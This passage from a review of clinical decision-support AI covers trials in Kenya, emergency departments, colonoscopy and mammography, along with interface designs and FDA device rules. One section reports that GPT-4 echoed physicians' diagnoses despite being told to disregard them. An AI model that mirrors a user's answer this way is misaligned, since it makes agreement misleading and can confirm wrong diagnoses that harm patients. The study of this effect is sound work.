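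Of the 111 specialists, 72 called PreA useful or very useful for decision-making, and 63 of those 72 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features. Such self-reports are weak evidence, but they suggest that PreA's reports had some effect on decisions.

### A check that runs while the clinician types

Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the patient's record as the officer fills it in. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can ignore, and a red pop-up marks a serious one, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

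Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* how much the timing of the check mattered. Penda first tried running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. The tool now runs as soon as the officer leaves a field such as the diagnosis.

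Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The drop in diagnostic errors amounts to one fewer visit with such an error for every 18 visits. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study came from Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in the result.

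*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same network. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Six family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group a patient was in.

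In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common, or the rating higher, with the tool.

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Appropriate diagnosis | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Correct antibiotic use | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of hypertension | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |

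The raw counts for treatment failure point the other way. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted figure allows for differences between clinics and between officers, and an invented example shows how that can reverse a comparison:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
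| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 400 (1%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 44 of 1,400 (3.1%) | 35 of 1,400 (2.5%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because more of its patients come from the clinic where failures are common. Something similar probably happened in Kenya. At the largest clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 310 and 723. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, although each was very imprecise.

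The trial's result is consistent with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it was too small to confirm a reduction of a quarter. The comparison may also understate the tool's effect, because officers in the two groups worked in the same buildings and some in the control group had probably used an earlier version of AI Consult and learned from it.

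The better diagnoses did not lead to clearly fewer failures, perhaps because about 98% of patients did well without the tool, which left little to improve. The physicians also rated diagnoses and plans from 2,000 written records, so an officer whom the software prompted to write a fuller note may have received a better rating without treating the patient any differently. But some treatment probably did change, because spending on antibiotics fell by an average of $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model. The tool seems most likely to have had a small benefit that the trial could not confirm, though it may have had none.

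The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which the tool shows when it detects a serious problem with what the officer has entered. The panel rated the tool's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. They therefore did not fully follow the advice in at least 723 of the 918 cases where the panel rated it favourably. The panel considered the officer's decision about the advice unjustified in 716 cases.

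Most of the advice here was right, and the more common problem was that officers did not act on it. In experiments with planted errors, the concern is instead that clinicians will follow wrong advice. Some officers may have had unrecorded reasons for not acting, such as a patient who could not pay for a test. The panel also judged from documents, with more time than an officer whose typical consultation lasts 11 minutes. Even so, requiring officers to acknowledge an alert clearly did not make them follow it.

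### When doctors stop opening the tool

The first version of AI Consult, which Penda introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when the clinician clicked a button, so it could neither help nor mislead clinicians who didn't use it. Eight months later, clinicians were using it in 47% of visits, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. Some skipped it because they were confident they could manage the complaint themselves. That confidence is often justified, but clinicians who are wrong to be confident will skip the tool too.

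Use can also decline within a working day. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports on a *Nature Medicine* trial of SHAKED, a tool that runs on several LLMs. The trial followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units of an emergency department, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. The odds that a doctor would open the tool also fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift.

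To see what 28% an hour means, suppose a doctor has a 60% chance of opening SHAKED for a patient at the start of a shift. After four hours the chance is 29%, and after eight it is 10%.

Yesil attributes the lower use late in a shift to fatigue, which is plausible, but by then doctors may also have a longer queue, or mostly patients whose plans are already settled. The decline over the four weeks could be partly due to the novelty wearing off. Doctors did not stop using the tool altogether, and the odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations. They may have been saving it for the decisions where it helped most. If they were instead too tired to click, they went without the tool when they were most likely to need a second opinion.

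Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Because doctors used SHAKED so little, we can't infer much from this result about what it could do for doctors who used it consistently. Suppose a tool would prevent 10 errors per 100 patients if doctors consulted it for every patient. At 30% use, it would prevent only about three, and fewer if doctors mostly consulted it about patients they would have treated correctly anyway.

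Penda dealt with low use by making the second version run automatically, but that brings back the risk of alert fatigue. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history triggered red alerts too often. The alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed how the officers worked too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold for red alerts.

### Does skill fade?

Clinicians who rely on a tool for long enough may get worse at working without it, which researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies that find at least one. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, it raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from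 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it. The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

A before-and-after comparison cannot establish that AI caused the fall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Sánchez therefore treats the study as a signal that needs further testing. Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Someone used to a marker on the screen might search less actively when it is missing, then recover within a few weeks. A lasting loss of the ability to recognise an adenoma would be much more serious, but the two would look the same in these figures.

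A later Norwegian trial found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which Norway's national registry uses as a stand-in for the adenoma detection rate.

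| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate afterwards looked higher than at the start, but the difference nearly vanished once the analysis accounted for which doctors had performed the colonoscopies. Neither group got significantly better or worse at working without AI.

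The Polish fall corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside both Norwegian confidence intervals. The Norwegian results are therefore evidence against a loss of that size, though they are based on polyps instead of adenomas and are still compatible with a fall of about five points in either group. Each group also has its own weakness. AI made no significant difference to the experienced doctors even when it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, three performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The other four were still early in their careers, and ordinary improvement with practice could have hidden some loss.

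Some studies also report improvements in skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on their own than those who had trained conventionally, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. In Korom and colleagues' study in Kenya, the share of visits in which AI Consult first showed a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. They suggest that clinicians were learning to avoid the mistakes that triggered the alerts. However, Penda was still adjusting the tool early in the study, which may explain part of the fall, and clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid alerts.

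AI could still be worth using even if it does erode doctors' skill. Suppose it raises the adenoma detection rate by nine percentage points when it is on, roughly the smaller gain in the two randomised trials, and lowers it by six when it is off. A clinic would still find adenomas in more patients overall if it went without AI in fewer than 60% of its colonoscopies. The figures come from different countries and patients, so the 60% is only an illustration. Patients would be worse off if their doctor had moved to a hospital without the software, or if it broke down on the day they came in.

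### A screening programme with AI

The mammogram experiments showed that a wrong suggestion can mislead a radiologist. MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme, tested what happens when AI makes its mistakes at their natural rate. It compared AI-supported reading with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Sánchez gives the results for more than 105,000 women:

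| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In MASAI, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. In the eye-tracking experiment, readers overlooked more of the cancers that the AI had missed. If that had happened often in MASAI, without enough extra detections to make up for it, the rate of interval cancers (those found between screening rounds) should have risen. Instead it was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher.

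The trial compared two complete procedures for reading mammograms and did not measure how much the AI influenced each radiologist, so individual radiologists may have followed wrong suggestions. The AI could still have helped overall if it was wrong rarely enough, according to the break-even calculation from the diagnostic experiments.

The benefit to the women is less certain. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers might have been found at the next screening without harm from the delay, and others might never have caused trouble in the woman's lifetime. Detecting cancers of the second kind is overdiagnosis, which exposes women to treatment they do not need. MASAI was not designed to measure either overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

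### Better than the clinician, or better than both?

In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians using AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. But fewer than half of the human–AI teams did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises what is probably the same analysis, by Liu and colleagues, and adds that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

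These two results are compatible. Suppose a doctor alone gets 70 of 100 cases right, an AI alone gets 85, and the doctor with the AI gets 77. The doctor gets seven more cases right with the AI's help, but the pair still does worse than the AI alone because the doctor rejected some correct advice. Similarly, in the trial of diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who could consult it.

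Which comparison matters depends on the choice a hospital faces. If a clinician will make the decision anyway, the relevant comparison is with the clinician alone, and a gain of seven points is large. The AI's solo score matters to someone considering letting it act without a clinician, but that score usually comes from cases a person has already written up. On a ward, somebody first has to examine the patient and decide what to tell the software.

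The pattern also appears outside medicine. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people and AI working together do not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. It found tentative evidence that results were better in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. Many clinicians get little such feedback. Most of the studies gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI, so they may underestimate what a team could achieve with practice.

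The evidence on language models is thinner. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with LLMs and found better documentation but factual error rates of about 26% to 36%. The three studies that measured time showed no overall saving. Clinicians with an LLM did not always outperform the LLM alone. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

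A seven-point gain in correct answers also does not necessarily mean healthier patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies and found that most of them reported benefits from combining clinicians and AI, but they usually measured short-term performance on a task. In the Kenyan trial, a measure of task performance clearly improved, but the effect on patient outcomes remained uncertain.

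## What helps clinicians catch a wrong output?

Even experienced and trained clinicians follow wrong advice, so researchers have tried changing how a tool presents its output, and when. Such a change has to help clinicians reject wrong advice without making them reject much more of the right advice. Let *e* be the share of advice that is wrong, *g* the points of accuracy gained when it is wrong, and *r* the points lost when it is right. The change improves decisions overall only if

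*eg* > (1 − *e*)*r*.

If a tool is wrong in one case out of ten, a one-point drop in clinicians' accuracy when its advice is right cancels out a nine-point gain when its advice is wrong.

### What researchers have studied

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies published between June 2013 and May 2025. Each had at least 30 participants and tested what makes AI advice more or less useful to clinicians.

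| Factor | Studies | Effect on clinicians' performance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's expertise | 34 | Similar benefit for experts and non-experts in 9, more for non-experts in 6, more for experts in 2 |
| Explanations | 19 | Better in 5, no effect in 6, worse in 2 |
| Whether the advice is correct | 13 | Usually worse when it is wrong |
| Attitude to AI beforehand | 11 | No study measured it |
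| Displayed certainty | 2 | Mixed |
| Order of advice and own judgement | 1 | Better when the advice came first |

Of the four most-studied factors, explanations are the only one a designer can easily change, but findings about their effect conflict. In two studies, explanations led clinicians to accept more correct advice, but in three they made wrong advice more convincing. Consistent with this, explanations barely reduced the harm from a biased model in Jabbour and colleagues' trial.

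Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and only three used language models. Just five measured clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together. In the other 40, when a design failed, it is often hard to tell whether clinicians distrusted the tool, ignored it or made a mistake by following it.

### Warnings and confidence figures

A warning cue marks the outputs that most need checking. Qazi and colleagues tested two cues together on 72 physicians trained in AI, who diagnosed six written cases. All the physicians could open recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. The treatment group also saw a traffic light for each case and ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks, as a reminder that it makes mistakes.

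According to the trial's registration by Qazi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the light's colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%.

Physicians who saw the cues, a coloured light and one line of text, scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference on the three sound recommendations, the gain on the flawed ones was about 15 points. That would be a large benefit from such simple cues, though the interval is also consistent with a very small one.

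The trial cannot separate the effects of the two cues. The benchmark figure might even have weakened the light's effect, since one study in Jackson and colleagues' review found that sharing a tool's performance figures increased clinicians' trust in it.

The warnings were also more reliable than they would be in practice, because half of the recommendations were wrong. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 15% of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, 84% of red lights mark a wrong one. If 10% are wrong, that share falls to 37%, and doctors may start to ignore the lights, as they do with sepsis alerts.

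A more basic problem is that the checking models can make the same mistake as the adviser. Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 85%, and two of the three checkers miss an error and each report 95% confidence. The light turns red only if the third checker's confidence is below 65%. If all three miss the error, the light is orange or green, and the doctor has a reason to trust wrong advice.

This example assumes 100 wrong recommendations, and that doctors would follow 50 of them if there were no light. When the light is in use, they follow 10% of the wrong recommendations that get a red light and 80% of those that don't. The checkers catch every error except those they all share.

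| Errors that all the checkers share | Followed despite a red light | Followed without a red light | Total followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| 50 | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| 70 | 3 | 56 | 59 |

With these figures, the light does more harm than good once the checkers share more than 57% of the adviser's errors. The trial cannot show how large the real share is, because the researchers chose the errors. It may also have made checking too easy, because GPT-5.1 was checking mistakes that people had put into ChatGPT-5.1's advice. In ordinary use it would be checking its own mistakes, which it may well repeat. Checkers from other companies should help, but they were probably trained on many of the same textbooks and articles. A hospital could measure the real share by running the checkers on errors a tool makes in ordinary use before showing anyone a light.

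A tool can also display how certain its output is. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of this. In one, showing certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the displayed certainty was high. In the other, explanations of low-certainty recommendations helped experts but not non-experts.

Reassurance from AI can change a doctor's confidence without changing the diagnosis. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed their own mammogram readings with AI. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. A resident who becomes surer for that reason may not have looked at the image again.

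### Who should answer first?

Recording their own answer before seeing the tool's should reduce anchoring, because clinicians start from their own reading of the case. It also makes any difference between the two answers easy to see.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) split 70 US physicians into two groups, one that saw GPT-4's analysis before answering and one that saw it after. The study reused the written cases from the earlier trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who could consult it. This time GPT-4 ran with custom instructions. It analysed the case, listed points of agreement and disagreement with the physician, criticised each diagnosis and prompted discussion. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system with the case, then revised or kept them.

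| Way of working | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Physician first, then GPT-4 | 82% |
| GPT-4 first, then physician | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of physician-first to 7.6 points in favour of AI-first). The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference. The one earlier study of order in Jackson and colleagues' review also favoured showing the advice first.

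The data therefore show neither that answering first helps nor that anchoring is harmless. GPT-4 was usually right on these cases, so a physician who anchored on its answer would usually have scored higher. Testing whether answering first protects against anchoring would require cases with wrong advice, and Everett and colleagues did not deliberately include any. The groups also differed in more than order, since the system automatically showed its comparison of the two views to those who had answered first, while the others could choose whether to see it.

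The 75% also needs some care because it is the average of the physician-first group's initial answers. Their rise to 82% therefore includes any gain from looking at the case again. Everett and colleagues plausibly credit the custom instructions for the improvement over the earlier trial, but practice with AI may explain some of it. Only 8% of their physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

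Reviewing GPT-4's answer sometimes lowered physicians' scores. In the physician-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases, stayed the same in 83 and rose in 52.

The trial also found that GPT-4 anchored on the physician's answer. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. GPT-4's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not seen the physician's answer, and in 48% when it had, even though it was instructed to disregard that answer.

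Such echoing makes agreement less informative. Suppose a doctor is right in 750 of 1,000 cases and a tool in 900, and their errors are independent. Even if they always name the same wrong diagnosis when both are wrong, they agree on the right answer in 675 cases and on a wrong one in 25, so an agreed diagnosis is right 96% of the time. If the tool instead copies the doctor in half of the cases, an agreed diagnosis is right only 84% of the time, yet agreement may raise the doctor's confidence just as much.

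A hospital can prevent this by recording the doctor's answer but withholding it from the model until the model has produced its own. The extra time is harder to avoid. Cases took an average of 688 seconds when the doctor answered first and 631 seconds when GPT-4 did, but the difference was not significant. After Everett and colleagues excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and was significant. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, that adds up to about half an hour.

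### Making people think before they accept

Answering before seeing the AI's output is one kind of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to reason about it. Doctors used such methods before AI, for example by pausing to rule out an alternative diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an influential early test with 199 members of the public. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. The three forcing designs required participants to click to see the suggestion, decide before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

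The table shows how often they identified the right ingredient to replace. The last row is an estimate calculated from the other two.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but participants with no AI did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that participants with a forcing design also rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions.

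If those estimates are right, *g* is 19 points and *r* is 5, so forcing helps only when the tool is wrong more than 21% of the time. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. The 5-point loss is very uncertain because it depends on a small difference between two averages, and the true loss could be zero. But a hospital that wants to add a forced pause to an accurate tool should first measure how much correct advice its staff would reject.

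Users also tend to approve less of forcing designs. Participants rated them as more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chooses a design by staff preference could therefore pick the one that protects patients least. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from forcing than other participants did on the full task of choosing both the ingredient and its replacement, but the two groups improved by a similar amount on the simpler step in the table.

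Later evidence from medical decisions is less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on assessing the risk of violence in psychiatry. In it, three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people less inclined to effortful thinking. *Who Does What*, a review of the roles people give to LLMs, notes that some studies found forcing can worsen automation bias and contribute to alert fatigue.

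Timing can have a similar effect without an explicit pause. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support for time-critical medical events. The AI's recommendation appeared at the end of each case, after many participants had made an initial decision, so it often made them reconsider. However, adding the recommendation to an AI summary of the patient's information did not significantly improve decisions.

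In practice, doctors opened SHAKED, an emergency department tool, less often as their shifts went on. Clinical officers had to acknowledge Penda's red alerts, but this did not make them follow the alerts. A required click is quick to make and doesn't show that the clinician has thought about the advice.

### One recommendation or several options?

A tool could instead leave more of the reasoning to the clinician by listing several options. Earlier research gave some reason to expect this to help. In one study from Jackson and colleagues' review, clinicians agreed with AI more often when it recommended an action than when it only described the situation.

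In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite of what they expected. They asked 228 US critical care physicians how to treat complex sepsis cases with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The AI advice came from a real model. Across 6,928 past patients, the model had appeared to do better than the clinicians who treated them, but significantly worse in complex cases than in others. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

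| Advice shown | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed it | Optimal choices they made |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 31.8% | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 43.2% | 42.9% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. No format differed significantly from no advice, so the trial does not establish that the recommendation helped. Even so, physicians did at least as well as usual with advice that was right less than a third of the time.

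Physicians seem to have managed this by adjusting the advice. The treatments formed a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. A physician who saw "no fluids, moderate vasopressors" could move to a neighbouring square by keeping the vasopressors and adding some fluid. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose a neighbouring square in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without advice, although that increase was not statistically significant. Neighbouring treatments were much more often optimal than those further away.

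Several physicians wrote that a recommendation had made them think harder about the patient. Some who saw several options found opposing suggestions frustrating, and many who saw options to avoid wanted to know what to do instead. Comparing options also takes effort, which may leave less attention for the patient.

The single recommendation did not remove over-reliance. Physicians chose exactly the treatment it named in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not significantly larger for good recommendations than for poor ones. Treatment doses are also easier to adjust than many diagnoses. If a tool suggests pneumonia and the patient has a clot, a clinician cannot correct the error with a small adjustment.

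### Links to sources

Linking each statement in a summary to the original document lets a doctor check the statement without searching the record. The best argument for these links comes from research on explanations. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI only when checking its answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

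Suppose a summary contains 20 statements, each with a link that takes 15 seconds to check. Checking all of them takes five minutes, which a doctor with thirty patients may not have. Checking only the three that matter for today's prescription takes 45 seconds, which is more realistic if the doctor knows which three they are.

Links don't help clinicians catch omissions. Mrs Adler's summary didn't mention her penicillin reaction, so there would have been no link to click. Links elsewhere in the summary might even have made it look more complete.

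Jackson and colleagues' review does not treat source links as a separate factor, so it provides no clinical evidence on them. *Show me the evidence* (2026) studied how evidence and explanations affect people's reliance on AI, but in fact-checking rather than medicine. A useful clinical trial would give doctors summaries with and without links, include both false statements and omissions in the summaries, and record which links the doctors opened. A trial that left out the omissions could make links look safer than they are.

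### Training

Training aims to help clinicians recognise when a tool is likely to fail. But in the few studies of it in Jackson and colleagues' review, educational interventions did not change clinicians' trust in AI, and knowing more about AI either had no effect on performance or harmed it.

Qazi and colleagues' trial of warning cues also had no untrained group, but the cues raised scores among physicians who had already been trained, which suggests that training leaves room for improvement. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's limitations with practice on cases using a chatbot. According to the paper, evaluation of automation bias at this stage of training remains limited.

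A hospital about to train its staff could fill some of this gap cheaply. It could train a randomly chosen half now and the rest in three months, and in between test everyone on the same cases, with a mixture of right and wrong advice. The test should include right advice because otherwise a course that taught doctors to distrust everything would look successful.

Personal feedback may be more useful than general warnings, but none of the 45 studies told clinicians how well they performed with AI. In Vinas and colleagues' experiments, doctors saw every patient's outcome but had to work out the comparison themselves, and this was not enough. Telling a doctor "you accepted nine of the twelve wrong suggestions and rejected four of the forty right ones" would give them that comparison, though nobody has yet shown that it changes their later decisions.

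## When is decision support regulated as a medical device?

Developers can sell decision support without testing whether clinicians catch its mistakes, unless a regulator asks for evidence first. In the US, the EU and Britain, the need for such evidence depends largely on whether the law counts the software as a medical device. If it does, the developer must meet safety requirements and, for many products, pass an outside review before sale. Otherwise, hospitals and clinicians are left to do most of the checking.

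In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long regulated software that developers intend for diagnosing or treating disease, but in December 2016 Congress exempted some of it through the 21st Century Cures Act. The exemption for clinical decision support (CDS) is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA calls software that qualifies "Non-Device CDS."

### The four criteria

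Software must meet all four criteria to qualify. The table lists them in plain words, with examples from *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA's non-binding guidance on how it interprets the law.

| | What the criterion requires | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software does not analyse medical images, raw signals from tests, or patterns from monitoring equipment | A blood glucose result from the laboratory | Readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
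| 2 | It displays, analyses or prints medical information about the patient or about medicine in general | A radiologist's written report | The scan itself |
| 3 | It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct their judgement | A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat | An insulin calculator for patients |
| 4 | It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on it | Options for kidney failure, with the guidelines behind them and how the patient's data match | Options for depression, without the full studies behind them |

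The first two criteria concern the software's input data. FDA acknowledges a continuum between a single measurement and a pattern. In its examples, a patient's average daily step count is acceptable, but a series of troponin tests (which show heart damage) over 24 hours is not.

Under the third criterion, FDA accepts software that aims to "enhance, inform and/or influence" a clinician's decision, so indirect influence does not rule out the exemption. Software fails the criterion when it gives a specific output or directive in place of the clinician's judgement.

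The fourth criterion concerns whether clinicians can review a recommendation themselves instead of relying mainly on the software. FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians what the tool is for, which patients it suits and what data it needs. Developers should also explain in plain language how the tool works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation. For each patient, the output should include the relevant facts and flag anything missing or unexpected. Developers may use another approach if it gives clinicians the same chance to review the recommendation.

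One of FDA's examples shows how much a developer may have to disclose. Software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites lists follow-up options after a mammogram. The doctor has plenty of time, and the developer has stated the software's purpose clearly. But the doctor cannot tell which facts from the record the software considered, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables mattered most. FDA therefore regards the software as a device. The developer could apparently change that by disclosing more, without making the model more accurate.

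FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because disclosing the basis for a recommendation does not give the clinician more time to review it.

### What FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace its September 2022 version, and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January.

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
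|---|---|---|
| Risk score for a specific disease | Fails criterion 3 | FDA dropped this statement |
| Single recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail criterion 3 | Mainly a matter for criterion 4 |
| Automation bias | Discussed under criterion 3 | Discussed under criterion 4 |

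Enforcement discretion is a regulator's stated choice not to enforce requirements that formally apply. A tool covered by such a policy is still legally a device, so FDA could start enforcing the requirements by changing its policy. Non-Device CDS status is safer for the developer because the exemption is in the statute. However, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can remove the exemption from a software function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, after notice and a comment period.

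As an analysis in National Law Review points out, the new policy does not explain how FDA will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. The analysis also identifies a reference to time-critical decisions that FDA had left under criterion 3, perhaps by mistake. FDA deleted such a reference in its correction of 29 January, but several of its examples still describe urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

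FDA moved its discussion of automation bias to criterion 4, where it defines the term and describes errors of both commission and omission. Some law firms mistakenly reported that FDA had deleted the discussion. The move does change the emphasis, because FDA now treats automation bias mainly as a reason to ask whether clinicians have enough time and information to review the output.

### Pairs of similar tools

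FDA illustrates its enforcement policy with pairs of tools that differ in one or two respects.

| FDA does not intend to enforce | FDA continues to oversee |
|---|---|
| Software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same software predicting an event in the next 24 hours |
| Software that summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis based on guidelines | The same software when it also analyses the image |
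| Software that chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Software that does so for acute back pain after an injury |
| Software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death during surgery or the hospital stay |

Suppose the two cardiovascular tools use identical data and each gives a patient a risk of 18%. A family doctor with a long-term estimate has time to check the blood pressure reading, repeat the blood test and discuss treatment next month. An emergency doctor with a 24-hour estimate has to decide now whether the patient can go home. FDA does not say how it would treat a prediction for the next week or month.

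Urgency is a reasonable criterion for regulation, because a mistake in an urgent decision can do harm before anyone notices it. But having more time does not guarantee that a doctor will check the software's output. The family doctor may have ten minutes for the whole appointment, and if a wrong score suggests that the patient needs no treatment, it may be years before anyone reviews the decision.

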